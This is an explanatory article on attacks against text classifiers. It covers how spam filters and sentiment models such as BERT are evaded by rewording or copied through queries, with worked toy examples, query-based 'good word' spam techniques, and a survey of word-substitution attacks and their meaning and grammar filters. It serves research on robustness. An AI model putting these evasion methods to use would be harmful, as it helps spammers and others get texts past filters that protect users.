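# Evading and copying text classifiers: attacks under word and grammar constraints

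## Text classifiers and the two attacks on them

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, news sites use them to sort articles by topic, and companies use them to tell favourable customer reviews from unfavourable ones. A classifier that labels texts as positive or negative is called a sentiment model.

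Anyone allowed to send texts to a classifier and see its answers can attack it without breaking into the machine that runs it. In evasion, the attacker rewords a text until the classifier mislabels it, while people still read it the same way. In extraction, the attacker sends many texts and trains a copy of the classifier on the answers. The classifier under attack is called the target model. Both attacks depend on how the target model turns words into a label and how much of that process its owner reveals.

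### From words to a probability

The simplest text classifiers treat a text as a bag of words: they ignore word order and register only which words occur. The model stores one number, a weight, for each word it knows, and one further number, the intercept, that applies to every text. To score a text it adds up the intercept and the weights of the words present:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

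Here b is the intercept, wᵢ is the weight of word i, and xᵢ is 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 otherwise.

In a logistic model, this score is the log-odds of the positive label, which is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the text is positive. A score of 0 means both labels are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The model converts a score s to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It normally answers "positive" when p exceeds 0.5, which is the same as a score above 0.

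A toy sentiment model shows the arithmetic. It knows six words, and every other word has a weight of 0.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| intercept | −0.2 |
| dull | −1.6 |
| tedious | −0.9 |
| slow | −0.5 |
| uninspired | −0.1 |
| funny | +1.2 |
| film | +0.1 |

In the review "a dull film with one funny scene", the words "a", "with", "one" and "scene" contribute nothing, so the score is −0.2 − 1.6 + 0.1 + 1.2 = −0.5. The toy model therefore gives the review a 0.38 probability of being positive and labels it negative. Any edit that raises the score by more than 0.5 reverses the label.

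The weights come from the model's training reviews and may not match what the words mean to a reader. Evasion by rewording exploits these mismatches. Most people would consider "uninspired" almost as harsh as "dull", yet its weight here is close to zero. A real model can end up with such a weight if the word was rare in its training reviews.

### Pretrained and prompted models

Most recent sentiment models are neural networks trained first on a large body of unlabelled text and then on labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) established this approach. Its model splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, in which common words are whole pieces and rarer words are split into several. It represents each piece by a list of numbers called an embedding, and training tends to give similar pieces similar embeddings. The model adds numbers for the piece's position in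 the text, and a stack of network layers then repeatedly recomputes each piece's list using all the others. The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The training program hides 15% of the pieces at a time, and the model's main task is to predict them.

To turn BERT into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues put a special marker in front of every text. The last layer computes a list of numbers for this marker (768 in the smaller version of BERT), which they use as a summary of the whole text. They add one new layer, which holds a set of weights for each label and multiplies the summary by each set to get one score per label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning, adjusts the new layer and the rest of the network together. Fine-tuning took at most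 an hour on a single specialised processor for any task in the paper.

With two labels, the log-odds of "positive" are the positive score minus the negative score, so the last step of BERT is a logistic model like the toy one, but with different inputs. The toy model adds a fixed −1.6 for "dull" wherever the word appears, while in BERT the contribution of "dull" depends on the words around it. An attacker therefore has no table of word weights to look up, and the practical way to learn what a substitution does is to run the altered text through the model.

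Developers now also classify texts by describing the labels to a general language model in plain words and asking it to choose one, with few or no labelled examples. Whether this makes fine-tuning unnecessary depends on the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since overtaken by newer models. On long film reviews, the best prompted model labelled 96.5% correctly and the best fine-tuned one 94.8%. On short film-review snippets, BERT and Claude tied at 94.5%, though Claude needed examples in its prompt. On news topics, fine-tuning won by about three points. A million requests on the short snippets cost an estimated $8 with BERT and between $192 and $600 with the prompted models. The literature review in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*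 (2026) also reports that prompted models come close to fine-tuned ones on simple sentiment but fall behind on finer emotional labels.

A newer kind of product narrows the gap in cost. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes systems that take a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. The first to be widely studied, Jev, came out in September 2026. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaces the specialised models from 24 research papers with Jev. With no training examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had learned from the paper's own labelled data. Fine-tuning remained the most accurate option, so a fine-tuned sentiment model is still a realistic target.

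### The test datasets

Research on both attacks returns again and again to a handful of English datasets:

- SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds short phrases and sentences from film reviews, with about 67,000 training examples.
- MR holds short film-review snippets from the website Rotten Tomatoes, about 19 words long on average in a sample of 200.
- IMDB holds full-length film reviews, with 25,000 for training.
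- Yelp holds customers' reviews of restaurants and other businesses, which researchers usually sort into positive and negative.
- AG News holds news items in four topic classes, with 120,000 for training, and serves as a comparison with sentiment.

A longer text gives an attacker more words to change. Valdes Gonzalez's requests to GPT-4o without worked examples averaged 333 word pieces for IMDB and 73 for SST-2, including the instructions.

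### What the attacker wants and what the attacker sees

An evading attacker wants to change the target model's answer only on particular texts, for example to have a certain review classified as positive or a certain email delivered to the inbox. The attack succeeds when it produces an adversarial example, which is roughly an altered text that changes the model's answer while still meeting stated constraints on things like meaning and grammar. Some constraint of this sort is unavoidable because an attacker can change a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see but can't change a text imperceptibly. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide from the makers of a software library for such attacks, points out that two texts nobody can tell apart are the same text.

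An extracting attacker wants a copy of the target model, called the extracted model, that gives the same answers on new texts, including the same mistakes. The attacker may use the copy to avoid paying for the service, or to search privately for texts that evade the target. The queries need not be good English or even make sense, because they don't have to fool a human reader. The attacker is limited by the query budget, which is the number of texts the attacker may send, and by the amount of information in each answer.

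That amount depends on the attacker's access, which comes in three levels.

An attacker with access to the weights can calculate the effect of any edit without sending queries. For the toy model, this means having the table above. Anyone who builds a service on a published model may unintentionally give attackers this access. For example, anyone can download the weights of Clef, a competitor of Jev.

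With score access, the attacker sees the probability of each label. An attacker who sends the toy review gets back 0.38 and can calculate log-odds of about −0.5. Deleting the word "film" lowers the probability to 0.35. The label stays negative, but the attacker has learned that "film" slightly raises the review's score. Tang and Zheng treat the probabilities as what customers of typed decision models buy, because the customers' software is supposed to sort and filter by them. Score access is therefore part of the normal service for these models, although Jev rounds its figures to two decimals.

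An attacker with label-only access who sees "negative" both before and after the deletion learns almost nothing from it. Only edits that change the label are informative. Outsiders often have only this kind of access to prompted language models. According to Valdes Gonzalez, the interfaces to these models typically return just a label, or a measure of likelihood that differs between providers. An email service that shows its users only which folder a message landed in also gives label-only access.

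### First studies, on spam filters

Spammers were evading text classifiers long before sentiment models became the standard test case, and the early research studied this problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary who knows the filter completely. The filter is a naive Bayes model, which is also a sum of word weights. Each weight is the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Each change to a message has a cost, and the adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that reduces the log-odds of spam enough to reach the threshold. If that cost exceeds the value of getting the message through, the adversary leaves the message unchanged.

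Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a collection with 481 spam messages, allowing up to 20 word changes in each. The unprepared filter missed 94 of the messages in their original form. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add any words, and 408 when the adversary could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. The synonym rule therefore prevented only 73 misses, an early sign that constraining word choice gives little protection. The comparison is rough, since one test represented an email by which words occur in it and the other by how often they occur. The synonym lists were also the only check that the altered messages kept their meaning.

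The authors then built a filter that anticipated the adversary's best move. When the adversary added words, the new filter missed 93 messages, no more than the original filter had missed with no attack. It missed 164 when the adversary substituted synonyms, although substitution had been the weaker attack on the original filter.

Few spammers know a filter's weights, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek objected to the assumption that an attacker has perfect knowledge. Their *Adversarial Learning* sets out a theory of how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to attack it by querying it. Their companion experiments of 2005, reported in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, are closer to what a spammer could do. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and asked how many "good" words,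 typical of legitimate mail, a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through.

An attacker who sends no queries has to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Adding words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better.

An attacker with a mail account behind the filter has label-only access and can do better. The attacker takes a legitimate message and a spam message, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the label flips, which gives a message that is only just spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this message, one per query, and any word that tips it back to legitimate is a good word. A slower version of the attack also collects "bad" words and adds a bad word and a good word together. The resulting label shows which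 of the two weighs more, so the attacker can find the strongest good words without seeing a score.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Logistic regression: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The logistic regression filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% fewer spam messages in normal use, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. Part of its accuracy came from large weights on informative words, and this attacker looks for words with large negative weights. Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

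The only effective defence they found was to retrain the filter often on messages containing the added words. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. This defence works only as long as the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can compile new lists. The authors said they assumed and hoped this would be the case.

Padding suits spam because the recipient only has to notice the offer, and stray words below it do no harm. It suits reviews much less well, because adding "funny" to a review of a dull film may well get it labelled positive but also changes what readers learn about the film.

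## What makes an altered text a valid adversarial example

If an edit makes a review more favourable, a change in the target model's output may be correct. Researchers therefore decide in advance what an altered text must have in common with the original.

### The definition

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define an adversarial example in terms of:

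- a target model F, which gives each text a label
- a text x that F labels correctly, and an altered version x′
- a goal function G(F, x′), which is true if the altered text fools the model in the way the attacker wants
- constraints C₁ to Cₙ, each of which is a yes-or-no test that compares x′ with x.

The altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n.

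An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs one particular label. The two goals are the same for a sentiment model with two labels.

The toy sentiment model from the previous section gives "a dull film with one funny scene" a score of −0.5 and labels it negative. Suppose an altered version must keep the meaning, add no grammar errors and change at most one word.

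| Edit | New score | New label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" becomes "movie" | −0.6 | negative | meets the constraints, misses the goal |
| delete "dull" | +1.1 | positive | changes the meaning |
| "dull" becomes "uninspired" | +1.0 | positive | bad grammar ("a uninspired film") |
| "a dull" becomes "an uninspired" | +1.0 | positive | changes two words |
| "dull" becomes "tedious" | +0.2 | positive | adversarial example |

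The last edit qualifies only if readers accept that "tedious" means the same as "dull". With a looser limit on the number of words, "an uninspired film" would qualify too. An edit must meet all the constraints at once, so adding one can only reduce the number of adversarial examples. A 90% success rate for an attack therefore means little without a list of the constraints.

The definition also assumes that the attacker starts from a given text. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition, which covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. A spammer has an original to preserve only when they must deliver a particular message. If any advertisement will do, they can try unrelated texts until one passes.

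### Four families of constraints

Research on images often uses only one constraint, a limit on the largest change to any pixel. Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that this limit is easy to compute and corresponds well to what people perceive.

Words do not come in such small steps, so constraints on text have to protect something other than invisibility. (Swapping a Latin letter for an identical-looking Cyrillic one is invisible, but that trick exploits how computers store characters and has nothing to do with word choice.)

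Morris and colleagues sort these constraints into four categories. They illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates the constraint.

| Family | What the altered text must do | Version that breaks the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | mean the same as the original | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | be as grammatical as the original | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
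| Overlap | share most of its characters with the original | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | give readers no reason to suspect an alteration | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

An altered text can pass one test and fail another. "Compares" breaks a grammar rule but leaves the meaning clear, while "winter's" is grammatical but reverses the comparison. "Gonna" keeps the meaning, but it was first recorded in 1806, so a reader who knows Shakespeare would notice it.

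Overlap is the easiest of the four to measure. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Turning "compare" into "compares" takes one edit, and turning "summer" into "winter" takes four.

Attacks differ in which constraints they are designed to satisfy. Synonym-swap attacks are designed to satisfy all four families of constraints. Misspelling attacks drop the grammaticality constraint and rely on readers to correct the spelling as they read. Attacks that paraphrase whole sentences drop the overlap constraint.

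An attack designed to meet a constraint can still produce text that violates it. TextFooler, a widely used program from 2019 that swaps words for near-synonyms, turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick" and "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction". Morris and colleagues built a stricter version that found far fewer but better adversarial examples. In one, changing "film" to "films" reversed BERT's label for a review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack.

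### When the text need not look innocent

Whether a text arouses suspicion depends on who reads it and where. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence that goes unnoticed in a young child's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

When readers are on the attacker's side, the attacker can drop non-suspicion but still has to preserve the content. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers know the stream is illegal and don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen, provided they can follow the fight. Morris and colleagues give a parallel for text, in which people download an illegally shared PDF. These readers know someone has altered the document and don't care, as long as its meaning is unchanged.

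At other times nobody reads the text. A company might run thousands of reviews through a sentiment model and look only at the average. An attacker who wants to shift that average could submit gibberish. A constraint on meaning would still be useful to a researcher studying the model, because without one it is hard to say that the model's answer is wrong.

### When a changed answer is an error

The reasoning that turns a changed answer into an error has three premises:

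1. The edit keeps the meaning of the text.
2. Texts with the same meaning have the same correct label.
3. The original label was correct.

Each of the three can fail, but if all of them hold, the original label is also correct for the altered text, and a model that gives a different label is wrong.

**The edit keeps the meaning.** Inserting "not" into "this film is good" adds only one word and four characters, counting the space, but reverses the meaning. Limiting the number of changes therefore can't ensure that the meaning stays the same, and intending to use synonyms can't either. In one positive review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is reasonable given the new wording.

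Morris argues that in such cases the fault lies with the test that approved the edit. Many attacks use a second model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and this model can also make mistakes. Morris calls a text that fools it a second-order adversarial example. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) found that few of the early attacks it reviewed were designed to leave the correct output unchanged.

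People do not always agree on whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. Their agreement was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A constraint on meaning therefore needs a cut-off, and reasonable people would set it at different points.

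To be a valid adversarial example against a sentiment model, an edited text only has to keep the original's sentiment, not its full meaning. Replacing "riveting" with "enjoyable" changes what a review says, but both versions are positive, so a model that classifies the second as negative is wrong. Many studies test only this weaker condition, which is enough to show that a model has erred. But an attacker who needs to convey a particular message has to preserve more than its label.

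The assumption that texts with the same meaning have the same label is fairly safe for sentiment, because the label describes part of the meaning, but it is false for tasks where the label depends on something else. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern English from Early Modern English, the English of Shakespeare's time. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

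A less obvious case is *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), where the target model labels personal stories as truthful or made up. Someone who went out for waffles with a niece and someone who invented the outing could write the same sentences, so the meaning does not determine the correct label. A reworded story keeps its correct label only because rewording doesn't change whether the events happened.

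**The original label was correct.** Datasets record one label per text, and readers do not always agree with it. The toy review, with its dull film and one funny scene, could reasonably get either label, depending on how much weight a reader gives the scene. When the recorded label is doubtful, a model that switches to the other label may be correcting a mistake. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), readers gave unaltered reviews the recorded label 88.78% of the time. Any study that counts disagreement with the recorded label as damage done by an attack should first subtract the roughly 11% that occurs without an attack.

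### People as attackers

If valid adversarial examples are hard for programs to find, people who understand the text might do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this on IMDB film reviews in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. The target was RoBERTa, a BERT-family model that labelled 93.8% of test reviews correctly after they fine-tuned it.

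Forty-three online workers each received four reviews to alter. They could replace individual words but not add or delete any. After each change they saw how the model's confidence had shifted, and the interface highlighted the words that most affected the model's prediction. In a practice round without constraints, the workers changed the model's label for 86% of the reviews. When they had to preserve meaning and grammar, this fell to 49%.

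The researchers then ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews. TextFooler and Genetic replace words with others that have similar embeddings, BAE uses BERT to find words that fit the context, and SememePSO uses a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. A separate group of readers rated each altered review from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with three or four ratings per text on average. The researchers counted a review's sentiment as unchanged if the mean rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label.

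| Attacker | Changed the label | Kept the sentiment, among successes | Added grammar errors | Mean queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 34.7% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 92.4% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 56.5% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |

People used far fewer queries, although this count excludes those the interface used to highlight important words. They were worse at keeping the sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of reviews that yielded a sentiment-preserving adversarial example, which was roughly 28% for people and about 92% for TextFooler. One likely reason is that the programs had built-in limits on word choice, whereas the workers had only instructions to keep the meaning and change the label. Among the successful examples that kept their sentiment,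 readers' naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between the workers' texts and those of any program.

The programs' sentiment figures are less impressive than they look. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Readers of the full review still gave it 1.0, the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest was so critical. The edit therefore counted as preserving the sentiment, even though it reversed the meaning of the sentence. Mozes and colleagues also excluded 80 texts with a mean rating of exactly 3, which is neutral. An altered review that readers rate as neutral has arguably lost its sentiment, so the true share of texts that kept theirs may be lower for each program.

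### People as judges

The largest filtering exercise of this kind produced a benchmark, a standard test set for comparing models. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including SST-2. An automatic filter kept only texts that fooled all three target models and had no more than 15% of their words changed. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them gave it the original label.

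On SST-2, TextFooler changed the label of 95% of the texts it attacked, but the share fell to 9% after filtering. Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead the annotators. This overstates how many failed for those reasons, because the automatic stage alone removed 60–80% of the examples, many of them for failing to fool a second or third model. Annotators then rejected roughly half or more of the texts that reached them, around 30–40% because they didn't agree on a label and another 20–30% because the majority gave a different label.

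The annotators had less trouble with misspellings than with synonyms. Before filtering, their agreement on SST-2 film reviews was 0.50 for TextBugger, which is based on typos, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. Readers can usually recognise the intended word behind a typo, but a wrong synonym can leave them unsure what the writer thought of the film, even if it looks fine.

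Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed more readers, 378 in all, and asked about more than the label. The texts were at most 50 words long and came from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, and nine word-swapping attacks produced the altered versions. Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, gave each a sentiment label, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later in the questionnaire, participants tried to identify the changed words and compared altered texts with their originals.

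Readers gave the altered texts the recorded label 71.86% of the time, 17 percentage points less often than for unaltered texts. For four of the attacks, including TextFooler at 85.9%, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE, the rate was 55.4%, little better than chance. Both use a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, but a word that fits can reverse the meaning, as when "excellent" replaces "awful" in "an awful film". Readers also judged CLARE's texts to have the fewest new grammar errors, so the fluency of its texts did not show that they had kept their meaning.

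Even the attacks that preserved the label did not preserve the original meaning well. Readers rated whether the altered texts kept that meaning on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The average was 2.11, and no attack scored above 2.67. An attack known as Kuleshov, after its lead author, kept the label almost as well as any other but scored only 2.09 on meaning.

The edits were also easy to notice. Participants thought that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones. When they knew how many words had changed, they identified just over half of the changed words. They suspected alteration in 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but in only 26% of those they found very clear.

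Real readers might notice less than these participants, who knew that a computer program had processed some of the texts. The researchers also deliberately included heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed. Length probably matters too. TextFooler, BAE and SememePSO all preserved the sentiment more often in Mozes and colleagues' full-length reviews than in these short texts, perhaps because the rest of a long review makes up for a bad substitution. But the two studies scored their readers' answers differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review academic papers, offers similar evidence. Its participants, who had experience of academic writing, found synonym substitutions in a paper hard to locate even after a warning that it contained some.

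### Newer attacks

Later attacks are not reliably better at preserving meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a competition entry that could replace or remove words. Human judges found that only 7% of the sampled texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The entrants attributed this to the language model that supplied the replacements, which sometimes chose antonyms, and to their own rule for deleting words. Nearly all the sampled texts came from attacks on a model trained to resist such attacks, which made the sample a hard one.

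Rewriting the whole text with a modern language model scores better on preserving meaning. Pfründer and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, rewrite stories so that the deception classifier would change its answer. Each attacker had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's confidence after each one. A separate group of 349 raters scored how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original, from 1 to 5. Unaltered stories averaged 3.56, Llama's versions 3.66 and the human versions 3.15. The researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human versions and none of Llama's. As in the 2021 sentiment study, people strayed further from the original than the program did. This check is loose, however, because a short summary can't show whether the details of a story have changed.

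Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as truthful, compared with 52.7% for the remaining human attackers. It made only 4.2% of the truthful stories pass as invented, compared with 52.2% for people. When the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the invented stories, without mentioning deception, the classifier labelled 35.4% of the results truthful after one attempt. When they told Llama to fool the classifier, the figure after one attempt was 53.8%. The classifier had originally labelled all of these stories correctly with at least 80% confidence, so ordinary rewording was often enough to cause an error.

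## How word and grammar constraints are enforced

An attack program enforces constraints in two stages. It first lists candidate replacements for each word it may change, then tests the altered texts and discards those that fail. Both stages use automatic methods in place of a reader's judgement, and the mistakes these methods make explain many of the bad examples in the previous section.

### Where candidate words come from

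The simplest source of synonyms is WordNet, the electronic dictionary used in the 2004 spam experiments. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but attacks usually pool the lists. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of the review "I highly recommend it". "Commend" fits, but the pooled list also includes "urge", which belongs to a different sense of "recommend".

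Chiang and Lee checked 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS, a WordNet-based attack, had made from AG News. Of the 26,600 replacement words, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the original word. A program assigned the senses and will have made some mistakes, but probably too few to change the finding that most replacements were synonyms in the wrong sense.

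HowNet, the database behind the SememePSO attack, describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019), one word can replace another if some sense of the first has the same sememes as some sense of the second. This gives more candidates than WordNet, which has few synonyms for most words and none for many proper nouns. But the rule ignores which sense the text uses, so it can still allow replacements that don't fit when a word is ambiguous.

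Embeddings can supply candidates for any word in their vocabulary. The program takes the words with the nearest embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These words can include antonyms, because ordinary embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in much the same contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive".

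Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, correct this by adjusting finished embeddings with the help of dictionaries. They define the distance between two words as d = 1 − cosine similarity, and move the embeddings so as to reduce the sum of three costs:

- for each pair of known antonyms, max(0, 1 − d)
- for each pair of known synonyms, d
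- for each pair of words that were close together originally, max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance.

An antonym pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9 has a distance of 0.1 and adds 0.9 to the total penalty. The pair's penalty reaches zero once the two embeddings are at right angles. The synonym penalty pulls synonyms together, and the last penalty stops the procedure from separating neighbouring words that the dictionaries don't mention. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

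After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, though "afford" is a verb and can't replace an adjective. The neighbours of "British" still include "London" and "BBC", which are related words but not synonyms. Each word also still has a single embedding for all its senses. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that an attack using such embeddings might replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor".

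The BAE attack hides a word and has BERT predict replacements from the rest of the sentence. The predictions usually fit the grammar, but they may reverse the meaning. If the hidden word is "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad", because it was pretrained to predict likely words and nothing else in the sentence indicates what the writer thought of the food.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tries to avoid substitutes that change the meaning by leaving the original word in place when using BERT to generate alternatives. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Even with the word visible, BERT does not reliably separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks *BERT-ATTACK* also removes antonyms with a dictionary.

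BERT can also supply embeddings that vary with context. For *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word and stored BERT's embedding of the word in each one. The verb "experienced", as in "what I've experienced here", then has neighbours such as "encountered" and "saw", while the adjective has neighbours such as "skilled" and "trained".

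To compare sources, Chiang and Lee took words that an attack had replaced in AG News texts, drew 30 candidates for each word from three sources, and looked the candidates up in WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind per 30 candidates.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
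| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee treat nearly everything in the last column as unusable. This is too strict, since a word can be a good replacement without being a WordNet synonym, but they report that most of these words were unrelated to the original.

The antonym counts are low, but they come from news articles and may understate the problem for reviews. The words that matter most to a sentiment model, such as "good" and "dull", are more likely to have antonyms than most words in the news. The attack also searches the candidates for a word that changes the label, and in a review an antonym is the most likely to do that. Even if a long list of candidates contains only one antonym, the attack may therefore choose it.

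### Hard filters and penalties

Most attacks use hard filters: an edit that fails any of the yes-or-no tests is out, however well it fools the target model.

The alternative is to make undesirable changes costly. SemAttack adjusts the embeddings of the input words to minimise

size of the change + c × g,

where g measures how far the target model still is from giving a wrong label, and c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the change small. It then replaces words with members of their candidate sets that lie close to the adjusted embeddings, so the candidate set remains a hard limit. This method needs access to the target model's weights.

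The toy review "a dull film with one funny scene" shows how a penalty on changed words differs from a hard limit. Its score is −0.5, and the label changes above 0. Suppose the attack minimizes the number of changed words plus c times the score's distance below 0, with c = 10. Leaving the review alone gives a total of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Changing "dull" to "tedious" gives 1, and changing "a dull" to "an uninspired" gives 2, because both edits change the label. The attack picks "tedious". If "tedious" were not in the candidate set, the attack would pick "an uninspired", which a hard limit of one changed word would rule out. With c = 1, leaving the review alone would give only 0.5, so the attack would make no change.

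Some attacks combine the two approaches. TextFooler discards candidates below a similarity threshold and, if several of the remaining ones change the label, chooses the most similar one.

The main word-swapping attacks differ in both their sources and their filters, according to TextAttack's list and the papers on the individual attacks.

| Attack | Candidate source | Main filters |
|---|---|---|
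| PWWS | WordNet | none listed |
| SememePSO | HowNet | part of speech |
| Genetic | counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity, language model, cap on changed words |
| Kuleshov | counter-fitted embeddings | sentence similarity, language model |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | part of speech, sentence similarity |
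| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | sentence similarity, cap on changed words |

### What the filters test

A part-of-speech filter keeps only candidates that belong to the same word class as the original, so it would stop "afford" from replacing "expensive". However, the program that assigns the classes can make mistakes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports such errors in the output of its own attack, TextFooler, which turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle" because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb.

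A word-similarity filter sets a minimum cosine similarity between the original word and its replacement. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours with a similarity above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose this setting by experiment to balance variety and closeness. Since each word has only one embedding, the filter gives a pair of words the same score in every text.

A sentence-similarity filter is meant to account for context. A second neural network, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and altered texts into one embedding each, and the filter requires a minimum cosine similarity between them. In the phrase "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when this filter was on and with "diction" when it was off.

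Changing one word barely moves the embedding of a long text, so TextFooler and BAE compare only the changed word and the seven words on either side of it. This makes each test more sensitive but does not limit how far the whole text can drift. TextFooler's pseudocode also compares each new version with the previous one, not the original. In TextFooler's attack on BERT, the finished AG News texts had an average similarity of only 0.57 to the originals, although BAE, for example, sets its threshold at 0.8.

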